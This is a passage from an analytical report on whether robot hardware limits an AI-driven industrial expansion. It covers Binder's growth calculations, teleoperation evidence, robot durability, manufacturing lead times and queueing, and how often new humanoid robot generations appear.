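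Kokotajlo's estimate depends on both kinds of progress. The first million robots would be only slightly improved versions of existing ones, so they might need few new cycles. The better robots Kokotajlo expects within a year would have to come from about three 16-week cycles or eleven 4.5-week cycles. Three might be enough if the first robots were already close to what factories need. Kokotajlo thinks they would be, because software has been the main obstacle and a factory robot could be useful even if it were slow at some tasks and wore out after a year.

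## The view that existing hardware is good enough

If today's robots mainly lack a good controller, robotics needs few new hardware generations, and it hardly matters how long each one takes. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues for this view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which draws on Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder does not think anyone has built AGI yet, but expects it could also do physical work, using machines that are fairly easy to build.

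### Skilled work with simple machines

Much of the evidence concerns what machines can do when a person controls them. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that programming costs several times as much as the arm itself, so it pays only for highly repetitive tasks that hardly vary.

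Binder also argues that most jobs do not need a humanlike hand. Some amputees farm, weld and do construction work with a split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble fast movements, but can still hold a brimming glass without spilling it. This is good evidence that intelligence can make up for poor fingers. It is weaker evidence about the rest of a robot's hardware, because a person using a hook still has a human shoulder and back.

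Engineers can also change the work to suit the machine. A robot arm doesn't need fingers to hold a welding torch if someone bolts the torch on. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a crossed thread from the torque, so a person mostly just feeds in the parts. In new factories, designers could add pins that guide parts into place and connectors that a machine can plug in. Robots could swap out a broken module and repair it on a bench, where it is easier to reach.

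### How much of the work needs a body

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much labour depends on robot bodies. Binder first works out which workers an economy would need if it mostly built machines, factories and power plants. This includes machinists and construction workers but excludes waiters and teachers. Binder then uses O*NET, an American database of occupations, to break the included jobs into tasks.

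| What the task requires | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| No body, because it is unnecessary or someone could do it remotely | More than half |
| Operating a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Inspecting, measuring or reading an instrument | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

Factory jobs account for half of the manual work, outdoor jobs for 32 per cent, and maintenance and repair for 18 per cent. Factories are the easiest to automate because their designers can remove much of the variation. Repairs are the hardest because breakdowns are not routine and the broken part may be in a cramped space. Binder guesses that "a few percent" of tasks would be impossible to automate today, mainly jobs done by feel where a robot cannot see and jobs that involve routing cables or other floppy objects. Robots could do a larger share of tasks, but only awkwardly.

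The figure of a few per cent is a judgement. Binder says that a rigorous study of construction would grade each task separately, and has not done such a study. The estimate also covers only an economy devoted to making more machines. Wiseman asked whether robots could do every physical job, so Binder and Wiseman could both be right. Existing hardware might be enough to build most factories but not to replace a nurse.

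People could do the tasks that machines cannot. Binder calculates that if one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. Lee expects a similar division of labour, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job. But in his debate with Cotra, he points out that the remaining tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. The 20-fold figure is therefore too optimistic where workers cannot easily move between tasks.

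### The growth calculation

Binder's August essay repeats the growth calculation from *The AI Industrial Explosion* with 402 American industries instead of 398. The method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder keeps the production methods of 2017, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and looks for the mix of industries that grows fastest.

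With a single industry, the growth rate would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k.

For each dollar of yearly output, a is the cost of the inputs used up, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the equipment needed. If a is 50 cents, d is 5 cents and k is 60 cents, 45 cents is left to spend on new equipment. The growth rate g is then 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 a year, and output doubles in about 11 months. With 402 industries, a, d and k become large tables, and every industry has to get enough from the others to keep growing.

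Binder finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of it, output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

The May version, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and uses much the same materials as a car. Its appendix assumes that each body replaces about four full-time workers because it can work nearly all week, and that the AI controlling it runs in a data centre. At a wage of $30 an hour, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. In the August essay, Binder says that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would not slow growth significantly. In the May version, however, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half, which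 is a large change, though growth would still be extremely fast.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to develop the robots. Binder said in reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the calculation assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already finished. "No new technology" therefore means no new technology beyond robots that can replace workers. The calculation is also optimistic about delays, because the third part of the series counts the time needed to make equipment and construct buildings but not the time an order spends in a queue, which took up most of the lead time in Suri's factories.

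Binder also argues that companies could deploy several kinds of robot and see where each one fails, and the AI operating them could report faults and propose better designs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, while the number of robots grew from near zero to tens of millions. Four years is long enough for 13 consecutive 16-week prototype cycles. So Binder's argument only requires today's designs to be good enough to start with. The argument is weaker if the first robots are too unreliable to help build the factories, or if each redesign means replacing much of the production line's equipment.

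### Operating robots as people already do

A reader of Inference's essay compared AI to a person operating a robot remotely, and argued that after an intelligence explosion "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, so on this view a far more capable AI would not first need years of robotics research. In the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant argued that a cheap AI that could operate robots as well as people do would make robots "wildly profitable", and that there would then be billions of them within a few years.

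Some demonstrations support this view. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, apparently under remote control. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), operators using the best remote-control method picked up a pen in all 40 attempts, but they took 31 seconds on average, compared with 7 by hand.

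Some of this slowness comes from the controls. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) found that on their fourth trial, people moving an eye-surgery instrument took a median of 111 seconds remotely and 37 seconds by hand. The gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds a trial. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that operators usually cannot feel the force at the robot's wrist and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. A faster AI controller with direct access to the robot's sensors might do better, so these tests probably underestimate what the hardware can do, although the AI would still have no sense of touch if the robot lacked touch sensors.

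*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes an AI operating robots directly. OpenAI's model prepared to use a Galaxea R1 Pro robot by reading the manufacturer's documents and checking the robot's sensors and controllers without moving it. But when the model used the robot to collect flowers, the torso overheated, which ended both attempts. In simulation, the model could succeed more often by taking longer, but on a real robot extra time adds heat and wear.

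Another objection is economic. If existing robot bodies were cheap and durable enough for most jobs, companies could already hire people in low-wage countries to operate them remotely. Yet Binder says remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. This is partly because remote control is slow. A good AI might remove that problem, but the cost of buying and repairing the robots would remain.

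### Doing a task once and doing it for years

A successful demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but not how long it can keep doing it. Brooks says nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, is mainly criticising the idea that humanoids will soon do everything people can. Binder's factories would rely on simple grippers, which Brooks agrees are useful. They disagree more about work that depends on touch. Brooks thinks robots need much better hands for it, while Binder expects engineers to work around most of the problem.

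Specifications can hide the same gap. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) compares the Astribot S1 robot with an average man. The robot's arm can hold 5 kilograms at full reach, compared with 3 to 5 for the man, and its developers also rate it as faster and more precise. The comparison doesn't cover touch or working life.

Unitree's G1 humanoid often overheats. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI said that a year or two ago it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes, then had to rest for 30 minutes to an hour. After improvements, it can work for 5 to 15 minutes and then rests for 10, so it works 33 to 60 per cent of the time. With that much rest, the robot in Binder's example would take 10 to 18 weeks to pay for itself instead of six, even if it worked as fast as a person. The G1 is cheap, so better motors and cooling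 might solve much of this problem.

Other faults appear only after long use. Some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up. The company's engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. A short demonstration would have missed this fault, and better control would not have reconnected the cable.

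### How much work, and for how long

The disagreement is therefore about what share of physical work today's robot hardware could do under ideal control, and how long it could do that work before breaking. How long it needs to last depends on its speed and repair costs. A $30,000 robot that lasts 1,000 hours costs $30 for each hour it works, as much as the worker in Binder's example. If it lasts 10,000 hours, it costs $3 an hour. A $500 repair after every week of continuous work adds another $3 an hour.

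If the robot is four times slower than a person, the work a person does in an hour costs $24 rather than $6, still slightly below the wage. If the weekly repair costs $1,000, the figure rises to $36 and the robot loses money. These numbers are illustrative and leave out electricity and computing, but they show that a robot that breaks down every week, as in Lee's example of the elbow motor, could still be profitable if it is fast and its spare parts are cheap.

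Binder thinks the remaining gaps "look more like product choices than physics", because industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kilograms and some have sealed bodies for foundries. But Binder accepts that nobody can judge reliability from choreographed videos, and that repeated breakdowns would be a practical barrier. Lee expects durability to take many years of engineering.

Existing robots could fall short in what they can do or in how long they last, and the two shortfalls would require different hardware work. If robots cannot do enough jobs because they lack touch or strength, engineers may need to design new hands and arms, perhaps over several hardware generations. If robots can do the jobs but wear out too soon, smaller changes to motors, cables and circuit boards might be enough, though each change could need a long test. Companies could start measuring both shortfalls now by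 having skilled people remotely operate existing robots in ordinary jobs for months, and recording which tasks the robots cannot do and which parts fail.

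## How long it takes to get parts made

Many manufacturers publish the delivery times they offer for new parts. The table draws on Protolabs' *Lead Times* for machined, printed, sheet-metal and moulded parts, and on terms from the circuit-board maker NextPCB and the mould makers Fictiv and ZetarMold. The gear times come from Shixin Proto's *Spur Gears* and LS Manufacturing's *Online Custom Gear Machining / Manufacturing Services*. The published times are not averages of what customers experienced. Most suppliers count in working days, and shipping time is usually extra.

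| Part | Standard offer | Fastest offer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machined metal, simple parts | 3 days | Same day | Protolabs |
| Machined metal, from partner workshops in the US | 13 days | 5 days | Protolabs |
| 3D-printed plastic | 3 days for most materials | – | Protolabs |
| 3D-printed metal | 5 or 10 days | – | Protolabs |
| Sheet metal | 5 days | 3 days | Protolabs |
| Small injection-moulded part | 7 days | 1 day | Protolabs |
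| Simple aluminium mould, to first sample | 7 to 10 days | – | ZetarMold |
| Steel mould, to first sample | 15 to 20 days | 12 days | ZetarMold; Fictiv |
| Four-layer circuit board without components | 7 to 10 days | 2 days | NextPCB |
| Circuit board with components | 3 to 4 weeks | 3 to 7 days | NextPCB |
| Custom gear | 4 to 6 weeks | 5 to 7 days | Shixin Proto; LS Manufacturing |

Finishing and inspection can take longer than machining. Protolabs machines a simple metal part in three days, but an anodised coating adds five days and a full inspection report adds three to seven, so a part that needs both takes 11 to 15 days. Fast services may also accept only small orders. Lesage's *New five-day lead times for your CNC parts* announced a five-day machining service limited to two different parts and five copies of each.

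Moulds for mass production take longer to make than simple prototype moulds. ZetarMold adds 5 to 10 days for sliding sections, which form holes and undercuts in the side of a part, and 5 to 7 days for each extra cavity. A steel mould with slides and two cavities would therefore take 25 to 37 days to produce its first sample. Castings also need tooling. For car gears that start as a moulded blank, LS Manufacturing lists two weeks to carve the mould and three days to form the blank before machining begins. A team that needs only a few prototypes can often avoid making a mould by machining the part from solid metal.

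Custom motors usually take longer to get than any other part. Rozum Robotics' *Custom Motors Development* describes two projects that took two and a half months and just under three months, including design, purchasing and building the prototypes. The company's published maximums for each stage add up to 64 weeks before it makes a pilot batch. Design can be a small part of that time, since Allient's *Custom Motors* gives a typical design time of under two weeks and a minimum of two days. Kollmorgen says building a robot joint around standard motor parts can save weeks.

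There are fewer figures on how long customers actually wait. Modern Machine Shop's *What It Takes to Be a Top Shop*, a survey of machine shops, found a median of 15 days from order to delivery at the best shops and 21 at the others. The circuit-board supplier Quick-teck reports that making a board and fitting its components took an average of 19 working days last year. Altium's *How to Vet a PCB Manufacturer Without Slowing Your Build Schedule* gives 20 working days as the usual time for a rigid board without components, two to three times as long as NextPCB's standard offer for four-layer boards. So an ordinary order from an ordinary supplier takes three or four weeks, but a customer who chooses the supplier for speed can often get the part in one week.

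### Which steps take unavoidable time

The fastest offer for a part gives a rough upper limit on how long the part has to take to make. Protolabs can ship some machined parts on the day of the order, so a workshop can program the machine, set it up, cut a simple part and check it within a day. A day is 5 to 7 per cent of the median lead times in the machine-shop survey. Setup is too short to be the main delay. In the survey, the median time between the last good piece of one job and the first good piece of the next was 37 minutes at the best shops and an hour at the others.

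Gears take longer because most need hardening. In one common method, the manufacturer heats the gear in a furnace so that carbon diffuses into its surface, then cools it quickly. Diffusion slows as the carbon goes deeper, so a hard layer twice as deep takes about four times as long. The furnace step takes anywhere from hours to a day or two. LS Manufacturing allows five days for rough machining of a car gear, two for heat treatment and three for finish machining.

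The rest of the lead time is mostly waiting and correction. Liu (2026), in *Gear Lead Time vs Quality*, writes that heat treatment and final inspection most often determine when a gear ships. Furnaces have limited capacity and process parts in batches, so a gear may wait for a slot and for other gears to share it. Machine Design's *How to Speed Robotic Prototype Timelines without Sacrificing Quality* (2026) adds that many workshops send parts elsewhere for hardening, and the transport and second queue can take longer than the hardening itself. Heat can also distort a gear, which then needs more grinding or must be scrapped. Liu, who runs a gear company, blames many delays on customers who change drawings late or leave out requirements. Suppliers have an interest in blaming customers, but AI could plausibly reduce these delays by producing complete drawings and answering a workshop's questions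 immediately.

Engineers can skip some of these steps if they only need to know whether a part fits. Machine Design suggests using a printed plastic substitute for this. But it advises that prototypes for durability tests match the production part as closely as possible, so engineers still have to wait for a gear to go through the furnace before they can test whether it wears out.

Much of the time needed to make a steel mould depends on the order in which people do the work. Fictiv describes a mould for a plastic part about 96 millimetres long that takes 12 working days from design to the first customer samples, about half as long as a traditional supplier would take. Designers spend one or two days modelling the mould on a computer and another one or two on drawings, while the steel is already on its way. Milling the mould takes less than a day. Machinists then use electrical discharge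 machining, which erodes metal with sparks, for details that a cutting tool cannot reach. Fitting, polishing and assembling the mould take about a day, often with the polishing done overnight. Adjusting it after the first trial takes another day for a small part.

Fictiv saves most of the 12 days by buying steel blocks already cut square (two or three days) and working on different parts of the mould in parallel (five or six days). Project managers also make sure the steel does not wait for the milling machine. Using a grade of steel that arrives already hardened saves 5 to 10 days of heat treatment, according to ZetarMold.

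A multilayer circuit board needs more chemistry. Sierra Circuits' *Standard Fab Timeline for Rigid PCBs* divides the work into five stages:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Etch the copper patterns and bond the layers in a heated press | 1 to 2 days |
| Drill and clean the holes | 0.5 to 1 day |
| Plate the holes with copper and test the connections | 1 day |
| Apply and cure the protective coating, then finish the surface | 1 day |
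| Inspect and pack | 0.5 to 1 day |

Manufacturers must drill holes before plating them and give the resin time to cure. But Sierra Circuits also sells a 24-hour service (*PCB Fabrication & Assembly Capabilities*), so for simple boards most of even this short schedule is waiting between stages or overnight. *Multi-layer PCB Manufacturing* (Brown, 2023) puts one pressing at four to six hours. Dense boards need several, because every connection buried inside the board requires another round of pressing. *The Economics of Reducing Cycle Time in PCB Fabrication* (Marsh, 2015) describes a Californian firm that could make a ten-layer board with four pressings within a week. The pressings would take 16 to 24 hours of that. AdvancedPCB offers dense boards in five to seven days (*From Files to Fabrication in Days*, 2026).

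Some of the delay comes before manufacturing starts. Marsh estimated that preparing the data and planning the job often took 10 to 20 per cent of the total time. Waiting for materials can add more. In Altium's example, a four-layer board ships in ten days if the maker has the usual laminate in stock, but takes 20 or more if it has to order a special one. Once a board and its components are in hand, Quick-teck's express service in Britain can assemble and ship it within three days.

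### How much of a lead time is waiting

Suri found that touch time was typically less than 5 per cent of lead time in projects at companies that worked with the University of Wisconsin's Center for Quick Response Manufacturing, and below 1 per cent in some of them. According to Suri and colleagues, the centre measures calendar time along the critical path, from when a customer submits an order until the first finished item arrives, including the normal queues, paperwork and transport.

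The percentage depends on which hours are counted. In Suri's 34-day example, the 20 hours of work made up 7 per cent of the total if each day had eight working hours. If the 34 were calendar days, the work took only 2.5 per cent of the total, which would include nights and weekends when nobody worked on the order. Machines that run unattended could use some of those hours. But Suri defines touch time as time when someone is working on the job, so the time a gear spends in a furnace or a resin spends curing might count as waiting, although a manager could not remove it. The unavoidable share of a hardened gear's lead time is probably higher than Suri's figures suggest.

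Companies in the programme have nevertheless removed most of the delay. National Oilwell Varco, which makes drilling equipment, made 60,000 different parts a year at a factory in California, most in small quantities. It moved the people and machines for one group of custom products into a single team, and over two years the lead time for those products fell from 75 days to 4. That is a 19-fold reduction, close to the 20-fold maximum for an order with 5 per cent touch time. The products' cost also fell by more than 30 per cent. RenewAire, which makes custom ventilation systems, reorganised in a similar way, kept 20 per cent spare capacity in each team and cut its lead time by over 80 per cent in less than a year.

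Suri chose these cases as successes, but also describes a failure. A manufacturer of specialised transmissions reorganised its whole factory into teams, yet still quoted lead times of about six months and delivered only 40 per cent of orders on time. Suri argues that reorganising does not help enough if the machines remain too busy.

Queueing theory shows why. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random at a single machine and take varying lengths of time. If the average job takes t hours and the machine is busy a fraction u of the time, the average wait before a job starts is

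W = t × u / (1 − u).

When a machine is busy 50 per cent of the time, a job waits as long as it takes to process. At 75 per cent, the wait is three times the processing time, and at 90 per cent it is nine times. Suri calculates that adding 10 per cent more capacity to a resource that is 90 per cent busy cuts the queue by 55 per cent. This model gives the same result, because the resource is then busy only 82 per cent of the time and each job takes slightly less time, so the wait falls from 9 to about 4.1 times the original processing time. Suri advises planning for machines to be busy less than 85 per cent of the time, or less than 75 per cent where jobs vary a lot, as they do in prototype work.

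The best shops in the machine-shop survey delivered six days sooner than the others, even though their machines were cutting 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent at the other shops. Quicker set-ups could explain this. The survey measured time spent cutting, but a machine is also unavailable while it is being set up, so a shop with quicker set-ups can cut for longer and still have more time free.

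Spare capacity can be worth paying for. RenewAire's president approved two water-jet cutters, although a conventional analysis showed that one would be just enough. A customer of Provan, the Belgian metalworker, calculated that fast, reliable delivery was worth paying 11 per cent more than a cheap overseas supplier charged. A robot company with engineers waiting for a prototype might well pay a much larger premium.

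A company can also pay to jump the queue, but then other customers wait longer. If AI led everyone to order more prototypes, queues could grow unless workshops added machines. In the model above, 20 per cent more orders at a workshop that is 75 per cent busy would make it 90 per cent busy and triple the wait. Shorter lead times across robotics would therefore require more capacity, though not necessarily new manufacturing technology.

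### What automated workshops have achieved

Automation should shorten lead times by removing work other than the cutting itself, such as quoting, programming machines and inspecting parts. Protolabs' *Online CNC Machining Service for Custom Parts* lists lead times of 1 to 3 days for the company's automated factory, 4 to 15 for its traditional factory, and 5 to more than 20 for its network of outside workshops. But the automated factory allows errors of up to 0.13 millimetres, compared with 0.05 at the traditional factory and 0.02 in the network, so some of its speed comes from accepting easier parts. It could make a cover for a robot's arm, but the hole that holds a joint's bearing usually needs a closer fit.

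Hadrian, an American company that builds automated factories for aerospace and defence parts, says in *What We Build* that its software interprets old designs and automates both manufacturing and inspection. OODA Loop reports that the company delivers machined parts fit for flight in 5 to 21 days, up to ten times faster than conventional methods. However, 21 days is no faster than the median at ordinary shops in the survey. Flight parts may usually take much longer than that median because they often need coatings and extensive inspection, but a tenfold improvement would imply 50 to 210 days at a conventional supplier. Ordering the same parts from Hadrian and several conventional shops would be a fairer test.

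Hanna (2026), in *'Adrenaline junkies' fill need for quick turnarounds with suppliers' help*, describes Elite Mold, a Michigan workshop with 20 employees. A car-parts supplier needed a prototype mould for an electric-vehicle battery component within three weeks. Elite Mold printed the steel insert on a machine that combines 3D printing with milling, and shipped the mould in 18 days. The company credits the printer with saving more than four weeks, partly because it needs less preparation and can run unattended. But Elite Mold also relied on a supplier that delivered a custom frame for the mould in under seven working days, and a slower supplier could have cancelled out much of the saving.

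These examples make it likely that automation can cut machining time from weeks to days for many parts. They are weaker evidence that it can do the same for hardened gears and very precise parts, which still go through furnaces, grinding machines and careful inspection.

### Revising one joint

Suppose tests show that a robot's elbow overheats and one of its gears is wearing out. The engineers design a new housing, a new controller board and a stronger steel gear, and order all three on the same day. The housing has to hold bearings precisely, so they order it from Protolabs' American partner workshops. The other times come from the offers above, and the allowances for shipping and assembly are illustrative.

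| | Normal (working days) | Expedited (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Machined housing | 13 | 5 |
| Board with components | 15 to 20 | 3 to 7 |
| Custom gear | 20 to 30 | 5 to 7 |
| Shipping, after the last part is finished | 2 | 2 |
| Assembly and checks | 2 | 2 |
| Joint ready to test | 24 to 34 | 9 to 11 |

At normal speed, the gear arrives last, and the joint is ready after five to seven weeks. Paying for a faster board or housing would not make it ready any sooner. If the team pays only for a faster gear, the board arrives last, after up to 20 days. If the team also expedites the board, the housing arrives last, after 13 days. The wait for parts falls to about a week only if the team expedites all three, and the gear and the board will then probably arrive at about the same time.

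The fast gear is the least certain part of this schedule. In its breakdown for a car gear, LS Manufacturing allows ten days for rough machining, heat treatment and finishing. With a ten-day gear, the joint would be ready in 14 days. If the gear distorted in the furnace and the workshop had to start again, the joint would take 24 days, the same as the best case at normal speed. Modifying a stock gear may be safer. An older Machine Design article, *On-demand ground-tooth gears*, reports that developing precision gears from scratch can take nearly a year, while one manufacturer could adapt its stock blanks in about two weeks. If the joint also needed a custom motor, it would take about 11 weeks even at the pace of Rozum's faster project.

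Late deliveries matter more for a whole robot, which has many such parts. The median shop in the survey delivered 95 per cent of its orders on time. If each order independently has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, there is an 86 per cent chance that all three parts of the joint will be on time, and a 36 per cent chance that 20 separate orders all will be. Teams can pay extra to order spares or use a second supplier for the parts most likely to be late.

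The 16-week prototype cycle in the earlier example allowed eight weeks for parts. If a team could get them in a week and a half, as the expedited offers suggest for this joint, the cycle would fall to 9.5 weeks without any help from AI. An AI that designed instantly would shorten the original cycle only to 12 weeks. With both, the cycle would take 5.5 weeks, more than half of it spent on testing.

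## How often new generations of humanoid and legged robots appear

Companies rarely say how many prototype cycles a robot took, but they announce new hardware generations, so anyone can measure the time between announcements. The table covers seven companies. Each date marks the first time a company showed a working robot with a substantially new body.

| Robots | Public debuts | Months between debuts |
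|---|---|---|
| Honda humanoids | P2, Dec 1996; P3, Sep 1997; ASIMO, Nov 2000; second ASIMO, Dec 2005; third ASIMO, Nov 2011 | 9, 38, 61, 71 |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Hydraulic, Jul 2013; smaller hydraulic, Feb 2016; electric, Apr 2024; product version, Jan 2026 | 31, 98, 21 |
| Agility Robotics | Cassie, Feb 2017; Digit, Feb 2019; redesigned Digit, Mar 2023 | 24, 49 |
| Unitree quadrupeds | Laikago, 2017; AlienGo, 2019; A1, 2020; Go1, 2021; Go2, 2023 | about 24, 12, 12, 24 |
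| Unitree full-size humanoids | H1, Aug 2023; H2, Oct 2025 | 26 |
| Tesla Optimus | First prototype, Sep 2022; Gen 2, Dec 2023 | 15 |
| Figure | Figure 01, Oct 2023; Figure 02, Aug 2024; Figure 03, Oct 2025 | 10, 14 |
| 1X NEO | Beta, Aug 2024; Gamma, Feb 2025; home version, Oct 2025 | 6, 8 |

Figure is a Californian start-up founded in 2022, and 1X makes a humanoid for homes. Oitzman (2024), in *Figure 02 humanoid robot is ready to get to work*, and Robotics & Automation News reported Figure's second and third robots when the company announced them. Timelines of Unitree's four-legged robots, such as the one in Robotics Press' *Unitree Robotics files for $610 million IPO as humanoid robot sales surge*, give only years, so the intervals between generations are approximate.

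The median interval between generations was 24 months for robots that appeared before 2022 and 18 months for those that appeared later. Intervals ranged from 9 to 71 months in the earlier group and from 6 to 98 months in the later one. The result also depends on how the intervals are grouped.

| Intervals grouped by | Median before 2022 | Median from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| When the newer robot appeared | 24 months (9 intervals) | 18 months (10 intervals) |
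| When the older robot appeared | 27.5 months (12 intervals) | 14 months (7 intervals) |

The second method makes the shortening look at least twice as large, but it is biased because it leaves out intervals that haven't ended. If a company showed a robot in 2023 and takes six years to replace it, that interval will not enter the data until 2029, so only the quick replacements count so far. Tesla's wait for a third Optimus is missing for this reason. *特斯拉安卓App曝Optimus Gen 3渲染图* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in early October that Tesla had postponed the robot's official debut. By then nearly 34 months had passed since Gen 2 appeared, longer than any of the seven completed intervals that began in 2022 or later.

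Newcomers account for all of the shortening. Tesla, Figure and 1X contributed five of the ten later intervals, all 15 months or less. The other five, from Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, have a median of 26 months, compared with 24 months for the same three companies before 2022. With so few intervals, that difference means little, but there is no sign that established companies as a group have sped up.

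### What debut dates leave out

A company can announce a robot at almost any point in its development. When Figure announced Figure 01 in March 2023, it published a picture of a robot that did not yet exist (Ackerman, 2023, *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot*). The table instead uses October 2023, because a post by Martin on NVIDIA's blog, *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*, puts the launch of the first version 10 months before Figure 02. Counting from the March announcement would lengthen the interval between the two versions from 10 months to 17.

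Figure 03 was finished only a week before its demonstration, according to eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?* (2025). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla, by contrast, has begun early production of Optimus while still changing the hands and gears, and that Gen 3 had not officially debuted a few weeks earlier.

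A debut is also different from a design freeze, when engineers stop changing the design so that they can order parts. Gasgoo's *Figure Founder* (2026) reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced on 13 May 2026 that the design of Figure 04 was final and that suppliers had begun delivering parts. That was seven months after Figure 03's debut. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) puts the start of assembly and testing later that month. In November, Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) described the robot as fully designed but mentioned no launch.

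Because companies work on several generations at once, the interval between debuts can be shorter than the time a robot takes to develop. A company that takes 24 months to develop each robot but starts a new one every 12 months will show a new robot every year. Figure says that building the supply network for Figure 03 took a year, so that work probably began around October 2024, about two months after Figure 02's debut. The company did not deliver Figure 02 to a paying customer until that December (Demaitre, 2024, *Figure AI ships Figure 02 humanoid robots to a paying customer*).

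The time between Unitree's generations depends on which robots are compared. Between August 2023 and October 2026 it launched at least seven humanoids, or about one every six months: the H1, G1, R1, H2, Superman, G1+ and H2-X. But the G1 is much smaller than the H1 and did not replace it. The H1's successor, the H2, came 26 months after the H1, and the G1+ came 28 months after the G1. TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026) describes the G1+ as an upgraded G1, so the G1+ may not count as a new generation.

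Companies also change a robot's hardware without renaming it. Boston Dynamics periodically gave Atlas new hardware between 2013 and 2024, according to Freethink's *Boston Dynamics retires dancing Atlas robot*, and Unitree reduced the G1's overheating without changing its name. Individual parts can go through versions faster than the whole robot. The Decoder reports that Figure's second robot, Figure 02, had "4th gen hands". In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, Figure says that its engineers also revise Figure 03's hardware in response to failures in the field, and that it upgrades robots already in use. Counting public debuts therefore underestimates the number of prototype cycles, probably by a lot.

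### What changes from one generation to the next

Figure has published the most detail about what changed between generations. Figure 02 had three times the computing power of its predecessor and a battery with over 50 per cent more energy density. For Figure 03, the company redesigned nearly every component. The new robot weighs 9 per cent less, and its actuators can move twice as fast and produce more torque for their weight. It has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as the weight of three grams. Figure developed the fingertip sensors itself because it found that existing ones could not withstand real use.

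Figure also switched from machining most parts for Figure 02 to relying on casting, moulding and stamping for Figure 03. These methods need expensive tooling but make each robot cheaper. Koetsier reports that a Figure 03 costs 90 per cent less than its predecessor. Much of the work between the two generations therefore went into reducing production costs, which comparing the robots' capabilities would not show.

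According to Koetsier, Figure has changed the hands in every generation of its robots, and the planned hand for Figure 04 has more actuators than an entire robot. Tesla's engineers told investors in October 2026 that the hand was among the hardest parts of Optimus to get right. Elon Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear. Wiseman also argues that robots still need better hands.

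Changes in reliability are the hardest to measure, because companies seldom publish failure rates. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the Figure 02 robot worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 parts. The forearm failed most often. It packed three joints and their electronics into a small space that was difficult to cool, and a circuit board relayed messages to the wrist through cables that flexed as the robot moved. In Figure 03, the engineers removed that board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

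Figure describes the failures as "minimal" without giving a number, and it has exaggerated its work at BMW before. Fortune (2025) found that until some time in March 2025 a single robot had been practising there outside working hours, although Adcock had said in February that a "fleet" was already at work. The wrist redesign is more useful evidence than the company's general assurances, because Figure identified a fault and a specific remedy. But without comparable failure rates for Figure 03, nobody outside the company can tell how much more reliable the new robot is.

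### Atlas and the eight-year interval

Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013 with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which wanted robots for search and rescue. It was hydraulic, with joints moved by pressurised fluid. Business Case Weekly's *BCW 35* says the company chose hydraulics because nothing else then gave enough force for the size of the actuator. A smaller version followed in 2016 and, with upgrades, lasted until the company announced an electric Atlas in April 2024. Chen describes the new robot as intended more for everyday work than for rescue (*Boston Dynamics retires decade-old hydraulic Atlas, unveils next-gen commercial electric model*).

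A better actuator was one reason for the change. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), legged robots began shifting from heavy hydraulics to smaller electric motors in 2016. That shift explains why an electric Atlas became possible, but not why it took until 2024. Unitree was selling electric quadrupeds by 2017, and Boston Dynamics' commercial quadruped, Spot, was electric too. A humanoid that can lift heavy objects needs stronger joints than a robot dog, so some of the delay may have been technical.

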